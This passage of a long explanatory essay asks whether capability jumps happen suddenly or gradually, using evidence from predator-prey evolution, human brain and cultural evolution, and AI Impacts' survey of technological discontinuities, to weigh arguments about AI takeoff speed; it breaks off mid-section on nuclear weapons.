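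These margins show that neither side has recently made a leap that the other failed to counter. They do not show how large the individual mutations were, because a 50 percent advantage in acceleration could have come from one change or from hundreds.

The researchers then used the measurements to simulate the last two strides of a hunt. In each stride, an animal can reach any point in a roughly elliptical area, whose size depends on how hard it can accelerate, brake and turn. The predator reacts one stride late. The chance of capture is the share of the prey's area that the predator can also reach.

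Running at top speed is a poor way for prey to escape. The prey cannot accelerate any further, so its path is easy to predict, while slower prey can turn more tightly and has more places to go. The predator does best when it is only slightly faster than its prey. More athletic simulated predators needed fewer hunts to catch something, and the number of hunts rose steeply when the predators' acceleration fell below about 80 percent of its real value. Real predators seem to have about as much athletic ability as they need to feed themselves, and more would bring smaller returns.

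In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described the life-dinner principle: a rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses the race loses only its dinner. Selection against failure should therefore be stronger in prey. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless found that predators were the better athletes. This finding is compatible with the principle, which concerns the consequences of losing, because prey can escape without being faster by choosing when to turn. Prey also have other burdens. An impala runs with a stomach full of plants, while a cheetah hunts on an empty one.

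If a mutation did make cheetahs much better hunters, the impalas that survived would be the ones best able to escape them. Over many generations both species could become faster while the share of successful hunts stayed the same. Measurements of speed would then show progress that measurements of hunting success would miss.

Wilson and colleagues think predators could still evolve more powerful muscles, perhaps at the expense of endurance, sturdiness or the ability to fight. Emily Bennitt, one of the researchers, gave an example of such a trade-off in *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey, study says* (Free Malaysia Today, 2018). Lions are big enough to kill large prey, but their size makes them slow. Cheetahs are light, which makes them fast but unable to subdue larger animals. *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators*, which compared its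 models with 36 pursuits by six wild cheetahs, describes a similar trade-off between speed and turning.

Some of these trade-offs can shift quickly. Wilson and colleagues suggest that if selection began to favour performance over saving energy, the mix of fast and slow fibres in a muscle could change within a few generations. The speed at which the muscle proteins contract would take much longer to change. An optimised system may therefore still be able to improve quickly on one metric if losses on another no longer matter in its environment. A racing greyhound, for example, does not have to save energy for the next hunt because its owner feeds it.

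### Why larger animals are not always faster

Body size might look like a simple way to gain speed. Bigger animals have more muscle and longer legs, and a mouse is faster than a beetle. But the fastest runners are of intermediate size. Turrini, in *Why Tyrannosaurus was a slow runner*, summarises an explanation that the ecologist Myriam Hirt and three colleagues published in 2017. A heavy animal takes longer to get up to speed, and by the time it does, it has used up the energy that its muscles can release quickly. Their formula for top speed is

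$$v_{\max} = a M^{b}\left(1 - e^{-hM^{i}}\right)$$

where $M$ is body mass and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to data. The first part, $aM^b$, is the speed the animal would reach if it could keep accelerating. The part in brackets is the fraction of that speed it reaches before its quick energy runs out. Because $i$ is negative, the fraction shrinks as mass grows.

For running animals, $b$ is about 0.26, so doubling an animal's mass raises its theoretical top speed by only 20 percent. A tenfold increase in speed would require an animal about 7,000 times heavier, and the bracket would start to cancel the gain long before that. The formula accounts for almost 90 percent of the variation in top speed among 474 species that run, fly or swim.

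How an animal moves affects its speed much more than its size does. Flying animals are nearly six times as fast as running animals of similar mass, according to the same research. That is still less than tenfold, and it compares modern runners with modern birds and insects, all refined over a very long time, whereas the first animals to fly may have been clumsy.

Biologists still dispute what limits the speed of large running animals. Dick and Clemente (2017), in *Where Have All the Giants Gone?*, emphasise that the stress running puts on muscle and bone grows faster with size than the body's ability to bear it. *Why are the fastest runners of intermediate size?* adds that very large animals may have little need to outrun predators, and that there are so few such species that a fast one may not exist. If so, part of the apparent limit comes from a lack of selection for speed rather than from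 mechanics, and a large animal could evolve to be faster if it needed to.

The limit also depends on the task. When large animals travel steadily instead of sprinting, overheating limits their speed. *The travel speeds of large animals are limited by their heat-dissipation capacities* concludes that the largest animals have enough energy to travel faster but would get too hot, so more energy would not increase their speed.

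### Venom, echolocation and hunting in groups

The hardest cases for the gradual view are traits that change how an animal hunts. Biologists call such a trait a key innovation if it opens up a way of living that the animal's ancestors did not have. Venom lets a snake kill prey it could not overpower. Echolocation lets a bat catch insects in complete darkness by locating them from the echoes of its calls.

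These gains are enormous on a narrow metric. An animal that cannot find flying insects in the dark catches none, so catching even one is an infinite improvement, as with the first Xootr scooter. A fairer metric would be the total food an animal catches in a night before and after the trait appeared, but nobody can measure that in animals that died out millions of years ago.

Comparative studies have looked for a different effect, usually by testing whether groups of species with the trait have split into new species faster than related groups without it. The biologist Daniel Rabosky argued in 2017 that this test can mislead, because a trait can open a new way of life without speeding up the formation of species, and species can multiply for unrelated reasons. He and Emma Goldberg showed in 2015 that a widely used statistical method often finds links where none exist, such as one between the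 formation of new species and the length of their scientific names.

Even a perfect test of this kind would count species, which is a poor guide to how well one animal hunts. It also could not separate the effect of the innovation from the effect of later refinements. Snake venom has been refined over a long time, so we can infer little from its effect today about the first snake whose saliva was slightly toxic. Although key innovations are good evidence that evolution can escape an old limit, they are weak evidence that it does so in one step.

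The benefit of hunting in groups is easier to measure, though the evidence is indirect. Wilson and colleagues predict from a simulation that one wild dog chasing one impala would succeed 8.2 percent of the time, about half the success rate observed in the wild. They think the difference fits with dogs catching prey opportunistically rather than in one-on-one chases. Cooperation may explain part of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much. Even if cooperation explained all of it, it would have made the dogs slightly less than twice as successful.

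### Humans as predators

Humans have passed the tenfold mark as predators. Chris Darimont and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that people kill adult prey at up to 14 times the rate of other predators. They gathered 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that hunters, fishers or wild predators kill in a year. The difference was especially large when the prey were fish or land carnivores.

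This is strong evidence that selection had not brought predators close to the most that any hunter could achieve. Prey had evolved defences against teeth and claws but had never faced anything like human weapons. An impala's ability to turn sharply, for example, is little use against a rifle. A hunter with a new method could therefore take far more than a better version of the old predators could.

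But no single advance produced the factor of 14. A modern fishing fleet depends on engines, nets, sonar, refrigeration and a market for the catch, which people developed over centuries. The rate also measures what a whole society takes from a population, so it rises when more people fish, even if none of them gets better at it. The factor shows that a new kind of predator can be more than ten times as destructive as the old ones, but not how suddenly it became so.

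### Cheetahs, horses and cars

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in another written exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky used running to explain why investors might miss the approach of transformative AI. Human brains produce a general ability that he called G, and a small amount of it does not make anyone a fast runner. Even a thousand years ago, the fastest creatures were not human. Anyone investing in speed before then would have chosen the muscles and tendons of cheetahs and ignored humans, whose G would later produce machines faster than any animal.

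Christiano objected that natural selection, not investment, was improving cheetahs. Unlike a company, natural selection cannot look ahead or copy a good idea from another species. He also thought that G should have been useful for speed well before anyone could build a car, because people could use it to breed faster animals. In his view, general intelligence would first modestly improve existing methods.

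In the comments, the writer Gwern replied that breeding horses was very like trying to make a better cheetah, and that people had invested heavily in it. Armies and aristocrats had bred horses for thousands of years, and horses had become at least a quarter faster since the mid-1800s. Yet the fastest breed, the quarter horse, reached about 55 miles per hour, against about 60 for a cheetah. Gwern suspected that physics would stop horses from going much faster, however much breeders spent. People became the fastest creatures on Earth by building cars and aircraft, so a forecaster who had extended the trend in horse breeding would have been badly wrong.

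Christiano asked whether breeders had really wanted a horse that could sprint for 20 or 30 seconds. Gwern pointed out that quarter-horse races last about that long. Another commenter thought that European cavalry would have cared more about carrying capacity and steadiness under attack. So breeders, like natural selection, were optimising for several things, and the horse's top speed is not a pure measure of what breeding can achieve. Horses and cheetahs are also closer in speed than they seem, since the fastest cheetah that Wilson and colleagues recorded reached only 53 miles per hour.

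Natural selection and human breeders worked on different animals for different reasons, and both ended up with a top speed of 50 to 60 miles per hour. That is good evidence that small changes to a running animal will not make it ten times as fast. It does not show a limit on the speed of travel in general, since a modern airliner is about ten times as fast as a quarter horse. The argument from limiting factors is therefore sound when applied to one design, such as the horse, but fails when applied to a goal that other designs, such as the car, could also reach.

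Whether the car was also a sudden jump is a separate question. One commenter argued that if people find the faster method after the slower one, there will be a discontinuity when they switch. Christiano replied that new methods usually start out worse than old ones and overtake them gradually. He thought there had been many poor cars before there were good ones, though he admitted he did not know the history well. He was right that cars started out poor. Karl Benz's 1886 car could do about 10 miles per hour, much slower than a galloping horse.

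The commenter answered that this makes a surprise more likely. While the new method is worse, few people work on it, so it has a lot of room to improve quickly once it attracts funding. People with a stake in the horse trade could ignore cars for years and then lose their business quickly. This is a good argument for a sudden change of pace, though not for a tenfold gain from one invention. It also gives forecasters a reason to watch methods that do not yet work well.

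The remaining dispute is over how much warning the poor early versions give. Christiano expects that when a lot of money is at stake, people notice a promising method and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. That is plausible for a machine that anyone can see on the road. Yudkowsky's example is harder to answer, because an early human who ran slowly gave no sign that humans would one day be fast.

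## Human cognition: one key change or many?

The evolution of the human brain is the best-known case of such a surprise. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The human brain is now three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has few if any new structures. Yet humans control the planet, while chimpanzees are endangered. In his September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the technology in a human brain but less than 10 percent of the effect on the environment. If a small change to a brain can matter that much, perhaps a small change to an AI system can too.

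### How sudden the change was

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* turns the argument into a timetable. It starts the evolutionary clock 500 million years ago, in the Cambrian period, and the AI clock in 1955. Going from chimpanzee level to human level took seven million years, or 1.4 percent of the evolutionary timeline. If AI followed the same schedule, it would take that step in 1.4 percent of its own history, or about one year.

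Alexander himself calls the comparison forced, and its result depends heavily on the starting date. The same step takes seven to eight years of AI history if the count starts with the first primates, roughly 65 million years ago, but about six weeks if it starts with the first life, roughly four billion years ago.

The change also looks less sudden when examined closely. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel et al., 2024) found that brains mostly grew gradually within each species, rather than suddenly when a new species appeared. Whatever changed in the brain also did not give humans control of the planet at once. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so our species lived by hunting and gathering for roughly 96 percent of its existence.

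### Better algorithms and bigger brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in how their brains process information, and only secondarily in brain size. *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. If making that brain four times as large had been enough to produce a human, evolution should have taken much less time, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. This argument is suggestive, but the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and a baby's large head makes birth difficult. Larger brains may have been able to evolve only after food improved or the pelvis changed.

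He makes a stronger argument from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going to something else, such as the immune system. But brains grew, so improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

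This answers one version of the argument from limiting factors. Improving one part of a system can raise the value of improving another, so progress need not slow as the easy gains run out. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each improvement to the hominid brain took evolution ten times as long as the one before. But his argument concerns a long series of improvements and does not show that any one of them was decisive.

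Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of the idea that AI could make a sudden jump in capability, does not attribute human evolution to one large mutation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he wrote that "it wasn't one optimization that pushed humans ahead of chimps" but a cascade of them. He guessed that understanding other minds led to better understanding of one's own, which made language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded people who could outwit their rivals. He warned that nobody can speak with authority about this sequence.

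### What selection was favouring

Christiano replies that the human leap came from an overhang, since selection had not been favouring science or technology. He adds that selection pressures can change fast. When an animal's surroundings change, an ability that made no difference to survival can start to matter a great deal. He thinks nothing similar will happen to AI research as a whole, because developers have wanted useful systems all along.

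He also distinguishes between what is good for a group and what is good for an individual. Knowledge passed down the generations has made humans as a whole extremely successful, but selection acts mainly on individuals, and someone who teaches the next generation barely benefits from doing so.

Alexander compares this to a company that designs better and better products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The leap seems enormous only because the company had neglected something obvious for years, which a company that cared about profit would not have done.

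Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees lack generality, which is more basic than the right selection pressure. Building a nuclear plant requires chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no ancestor ever needed, so selection could not have produced them one by one. Humans can learn them all because a brain that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans also works for nuclear physics. He agreed that the path would look somewhat different if someone were selecting for generality directly. But human evolution shows that a brain can gain a huge range of abilities through a fairly small number of genetic changes.

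This is still a good point after Christiano's reply. Selection may explain why the change happened when it did, but the change could not have happened unless such a design was within reach. We don't know whether people looking for that design would first have found versions that were half as general but already useful.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that because evolution moves in small steps, a sharp rise in ability would mean that some small steps produced large gains. An AI developer who takes similar steps could then see a similar jump. A commenter replied that the rise may have been gradual. If selection for intelligence simply began late, ability could have risen steadily and still look sudden next to the hundreds of millions of years before it, so the timing alone fits both accounts.

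### Was culture neglected, or was it useless?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* in 2020 to examine Christiano's reply more closely. He concentrates on culture, meaning skills such as language, imitation and teaching, because it is easier to imagine an early form of culture than an early form of science. Chimpanzees are fairly good at remembering things and at reading one another's emotions. But no other animal has anything close to human language, including parrots, which can pronounce words perfectly well. Ngo considers three possible reasons and gives rough probabilities that each is the most important:

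| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| It is not very useful until other mental and social skills are good enough | 40% |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% |
| It is too complex for animals without those other skills to evolve | 15% |

Only the 45 percent explanation clearly supports Christiano. If culture is useless or unattainable until other skills reach some level, then AI ability could also rise abruptly, even though developers want it to rise. Ngo notes that culture may become far more useful as copying grows more accurate or groups grow larger.

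There are good reasons why selection might have neglected culture. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. Speakers can also lie, and listeners may never reciprocate. But Ngo points out that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting within families. If early culture had been even more useful than altruism, it is odd that chimpanzees have altruism but so little culture. Ngo still considers neglect the most likely explanation, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of intensive breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

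One commenter objected that simple changes must have been available, since humans evolved. Ngo replied that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in about 100,000 years, far less than the time since humans and chimpanzees diverged. He also imagined someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. He expects Christiano to predict that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than humans' was, but he leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt.

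The commenter then asked what it means for culture to be "useful" to a monkey. Will a monkey born with slightly more culture have more offspring? If not, selection would not have favoured culture, even if it would eventually help to build a civilisation.

Evolution may have neglected culture because culture was useless below some threshold. A single talker in a silent group gains almost nothing, so selection doesn't favor the talent, but in a group where everyone can talk, a better talker may gain a lot. AI developers could avoid this neglect by working on such a skill anyway, but they might still see few results until they crossed the threshold.

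Another reader tried to put a number on Ngo's doubts. Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and had given a 30 percent chance that AI developers will not overlook such changes. If Christiano's argument needs both and they are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo still moved only a little towards expecting a fast takeoff. He explained that his essay rebutted a rebuttal of one piece of evidence for a broader claim, and that by that stage it was no longer clear that they were arguing about the right thing. Alexander reached a similar view for different reasons, concluding that the chimpanzee comparison should not count for much.

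### One mutation for language

The most specific claim that a single change made us human comes from linguistics, where Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky defend it in *Why Only Us* (2016). They think the core of human language is one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a new unit. Merge joins "the" and "book" into "the book", and then joins "read" to the result. Because it can work on its own output, it can generate an unlimited number of sentences.

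*Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019) sets out the argument for a single mutation before criticising it. According to that argument, human symbolic behaviour increased sharply at some point between the appearance of anatomically modern humans and a single migration out of Africa, roughly 100,000 years ago, which left too little time for a long series of mutations. Merge also supposedly has no simpler parts, so nobody could have had half of it. The conclusion is that a single genetic change must have produced Merge in one person or a few.

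The first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to. Berwick and Chomsky answer that Merge first helped people to think, and that speech came later. *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, which they wrote with two colleagues in 2014, accordingly distinguishes language from communication. If they are right, Merge is what an advocate of sudden jumps is looking for, a single indivisible change that makes many kinds of thought possible.

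To test whether evolutionary theory supports this account, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, calculated two probabilities. The first is the chance that a mutation of a given benefit occurs at all. The second is the chance that it then spreads to everyone, in a population with an effective size of no more than about 15,000. For a mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction $s$, the standard formula for the chance of spreading through a population of effective size $N$ is

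$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

In a population of 15,000, the denominator is practically 1 for any benefit worth considering. A mutation with a 1 percent benefit spreads to everyone about 2 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent benefit does so about 63 percent of the time. Once it exists, the mutation with the larger benefit is about 32 times as likely to spread to everyone.

But large beneficial mutations are extremely rare. To estimate how rare, de Boer and colleagues used extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 percent. The chance that a helpful mutation has a benefit of at least 50 percent is then $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. Forty-one successive mutations, each with a benefit of 1 percent, would produce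 the same total gain. Even if each had to wait for the previous one, the series would arrive about $10^{18}$ times sooner than the single large mutation.

Most mutations with very small effects die out by chance, as Kimura pointed out, and a population would need a great many of them to achieve much in a limited time. De Boer and colleagues conclude that the most likely history is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

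That result assumes that the mutation for Merge came from the same distribution as other helpful mutations. A defender of Berwick and Chomsky could answer that it was a rare exception, and that we could not be discussing it if it had not happened. The calculation can't rule that out. But it does mean that evolutionary theory gives no independent support to the single-mutation hypothesis, so the case for it has to rest on evidence from linguistics, genetics and archaeology.

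The argument from linguistics is weaker than it looks, because an operation that is simple to describe can still require many changes to the brain. Standing on two legs, for example, is simple to describe but required many changes to the skeleton. The archaeological premise has also lost support. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* cites growing evidence that *Homo sapiens* developed through several steps in several populations, and did not leave Africa in a single group. Cedric Boeckx co-wrote both this paper and the study by de Boer and colleagues, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

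### The search for a decisive gene

For a time, the gene FOXP2 seemed to be a candidate for the decisive change. In 2001 Cecilia Lai and colleagues traced a severe speech disorder in a British family to a mutation in this gene. About half the family had the disorder, and everyone who had it carried the mutation. The following year, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the human version of the protein differs from the chimpanzee version at only two positions. They also found signs that selection had spread a new variant of the gene through the human population within the last 200,000 years, which fitted a recent origin of language.

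Later evidence undermined this account. In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both changes in Neanderthal DNA. The simplest explanation is that the changes are older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans, which happened more than 500,000 years ago. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a larger and more diverse set of genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2 in humans. The earlier signal of selection came largely from a small sample and its mix of populations.

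The gene still matters for speech, since damage to it causes a speech disorder. But a gene can be necessary for an ability without having created it, just as a car needs a working fuel pump but adding a fuel pump to a cart would not make it a car.

Other single genes may have had substantial effects on the brain. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the human gene ARHGAP11B, which chimpanzees lack, into marmoset embryos. The fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex, the outer part of the brain important for reasoning and language. So a single genetic change can have more than a tiny effect on the brain. But nobody has shown that a marmoset with a larger cortex thinks more like a human, and Neanderthals had this gene too.

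Counts of brain cells also suggest that humans are less exceptional than they seem. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. They estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion and rhesus monkeys about 6.4 billion. The increase from monkey to chimpanzee (about 4.4 times) is therefore at least as large as the increase from chimpanzee to human (about 3.1 times).

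*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the two steps as about equal and uses them to support the sudden view, because one produced a somewhat cleverer animal and the other led to spacecraft. This would be strong evidence of a threshold between chimpanzees and humans if neurons were all that mattered, but a brain's effect on the world clearly also depends on the body and habits that go with it. One count found about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number, yet pilot whales have no technology. They also have no hands and live in water, where they cannot light a fire.

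### How culture compounds

If a small biological change did have enormous effects, something must have amplified it, most likely culture. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 human children aged two and a half. The set included physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, and social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution to a problem.

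| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

At this age, children were no better than chimpanzees at understanding the physical world but about twice as good at learning from others. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the apes had to learn from another species. It also doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees would be equal on physical tasks, since human brains keep developing for many years. Still, it suggests that humans' early advantage is more in learning from others than in working things out alone.

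AI Impacts also points out that much of human success comes from what people can do in groups, so the leap may have been in group intelligence rather than individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had modern human brains and ate the same plant as the Yandruwandha, nardoo, but they wasted away because they lacked the local people's accumulated knowledge of how to prepare it.

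Cultural knowledge grows when people keep most of what earlier generations learned and add to it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains that this changed so much because, in a species without culture, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture preserves part of that learning. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, note that this process creates useful tools much faster than genetic evolution can. They add that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that don't learn from one another.

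A simple model shows how culture can turn a small change into a large one. Let $K$ be the number of skills a group has. Each generation keeps a fraction $p$ of them, invents $g$ new skills for each existing one, and discovers $\lambda$ skills from scratch:

$$K_{\text{next}} = (p + g)K + \lambda$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.97, $g$ is 0.02 and $\lambda$ is 1. A group with 100 skills then forgets three per generation and gains three, so it stays at 100 forever. If slightly better memory or more patient teaching raises $p$ to 0.985, the group forgets only 1.5 skills and still gains three, so the next generation has 101.5. Nobody would notice the difference, but $p + g$ is now greater than 1, so growth never stops. The group reaches 1,000 skills after about 278 generations, or roughly 7,000 years, and almost 44,000 after 1,000 generations.

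In this example, a tiny biological change produces an immediate gain of 1.5 percent. The tenfold gain comes from hundreds of later inventions. In the terms used for aircraft and superconductors, this is a lasting change of pace rather than a jump in level. An observer who compared only the first and last generations would see a huge leap and might look for an equally huge cause.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes the human transition similarly. An idea survives if each person who holds it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Once ideas could spread this way between human brains, a second kind of evolution began, which was faster than genetic evolution and did not start over when a brain died. The essay calls this the most interesting event since life began.

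Henrich argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Cooking is a plausible example. Cooked food is easier to digest, so people who cooked could support a larger brain with a smaller gut, and a larger brain made it easier to learn skills such as cooking. If so, the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is partly due to culture, and it makes little sense to ask which single change came first and caused the rest.

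The feedback can also work in reverse. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Henrich argued in 2004 that its small population then lost difficult skills, such as making bone tools and fitted clothing, because too few experts remained to teach them. Other researchers dispute both the losses and the explanation. If he is right, people with the same brains can be above or below the threshold, depending on how many are in contact.

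Some animals come closer to the threshold than biologists used to think. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the solution. Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result for bumblebees in the same year. Both species can learn from others what they do not manage to invent alone. These results make it less plausible that a single mutation gave humans culture, and suggest that humans improved on an ability that already existed.

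### What each explanation would mean for AI

If one discrete change made humans so capable, AI systems may lack a similar component. They would then remain poor at a wide range of tasks until somebody discovered it, and soon afterwards would improve at all of them together. People who think a more brain-like learning algorithm would transform AI expect something like this. Human evolution gives them little support, because geneticists have found no such change and the calculations of de Boer and colleagues suggest that one is unlikely. However, those calculations apply to random mutations, and AI researchers do not search at random.

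If the human leap came from an overhang instead, AI should jump only in abilities that developers neglect. Ngo's example is neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI. Interest in them collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers also resemble natural selection more than Christiano's reply suggests, because they often train systems on tasks that are easy to measure, such as predicting text, and hope that more valuable skills will follow.

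Ngo adds that a delay in finding an idea could make the jump larger. If the idea works better with more computation, researchers who find it late will have far more computers to run it on. But a method that needs a tenth of the computation gives a tenfold gain whether a developer has one computer or a million, so the jump grows with the delay only if the method's advantage increases with scale.

The evidence on culture best fits a threshold. If there is a threshold, ordinary improvements could take AI past it and produce a jump in results without any great discovery. Alexander gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same.

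AI may not be able to cross the same threshold that humans did, since language models already learn from humanity's accumulated written knowledge. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that no comparable gain is available to AI research. Developers train each new leading model from scratch, but they use so much more computation than for the last one that reusing all the earlier work would add relatively little. A closer parallel to early human culture would be many AI systems that promptly shared whatever each one learned on the job. Another possible threshold is the point at which each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of similar size.

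Yudkowsky compares that point to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes even slightly more than one further split on average, and dies away if it causes slightly less than one. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky gives the average for Fermi's reactor as 1.0006, which was enough to double the reaction's intensity every two minutes. The 57th layer raised the average above one, though it was much like the 56 before it.

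Fermi was not surprised, because he had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. He could calculate this because he knew which quantity mattered and could measure it as the pile grew. Someone with the right theory can therefore see a threshold coming well in advance. As one commenter on his essay pointed out, Yudkowsky had not produced a comparable model for AI, so his example shows that a sudden takeoff is possible, but not when it would happen or how likely it is.

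## Past technologies: how often one invention broke the trend

Inventions are common and often leave records, whereas human intelligence evolved only once and nobody measured it at the time. Researchers can therefore count how often an invention put a metric far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts made such a count and last revised it substantially in April 2020.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good examples, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They set many suggestions aside because they found no historical data for them. The study covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the length of bridges to deaths from syphilis.

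AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its sample is not random. It says its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, and treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

To extrapolate past progress, the researchers assumed that each trend was a straight line or an exponential curve unless it was very clearly something else. They calculated the earlier rate from the first and last points of a chosen period, without fitting a line to the points between. When a trend suddenly sped up, they waited for a second fast step before expecting the new pace to last.

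The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was nearly five times as tall as any earlier structure in the data. The Meidum pyramid, built about 40 years later, was 50% taller than Djoser. Measured against the slow progress of earlier millennia, Meidum was over 1,000 years ahead of its time. The researchers did not call this second jump robust, because nobody could say what trend to expect after Djoser.

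### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that each produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one metric. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Because one event can affect several metrics, the 63 events account for 88 jumps, 39 of them equal to at least a century of progress. An earlier edition counted 68 jumps, 37 of them that large. About half of the 88 jumps are in ship size and building height.

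The ten events look different when one asks how many times better each was than the previous record:

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 4.8 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Weight of ships | 400 | 5 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 32 |
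| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | 132 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | 7,000 | 2,400 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
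| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest operating temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

Six of the ten jumps were less than tenfold. Where progress has been slow, even a doubling can equal more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Of all 88 jumps, only eight improved their metric at least tenfold, and those eight occurred in six of the 38 trends.

The tenfold gains in the table came from replacing ships with telegraph cables, aircraft with rockets, and chemical explosives with nuclear ones. The second telegraph cable is a partial exception, since it replaced another cable, but the first had barely worked. The first cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

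Some famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin made syphilis much easier to treat, but American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. An older drug seems to have worked about as well when patients took it, though it was far more unpleasant. After the printing press, the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but the jump at the time was not much bigger than the jumps in nearby centuries.

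### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the strongest case for a sudden leap. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, scores about 0.5. The best explosive in 1942 scored about 1.85. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing and machinery.

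Explosives had taken 1,142 years to become 3.7 times as powerful. If that growth was exponential, the size of the jump is

$$1{,}142 \times \frac{\ln(4500/1.85)}{\ln(1.85/0.5)} - 3 \approx 6{,}800 \text{ years}$$

The size of the jump depends on the assumed trend, but the conclusion holds under both alternatives tested. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tests a straight line and an exponential curve that leaves out gunpowder, and both put the jump at more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

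Energy per kilogram matters if the aim is a light bomb. If the aim is a cheap one, energy per dollar may be a better measure of progress, as AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests. On that metric the jump disappears:

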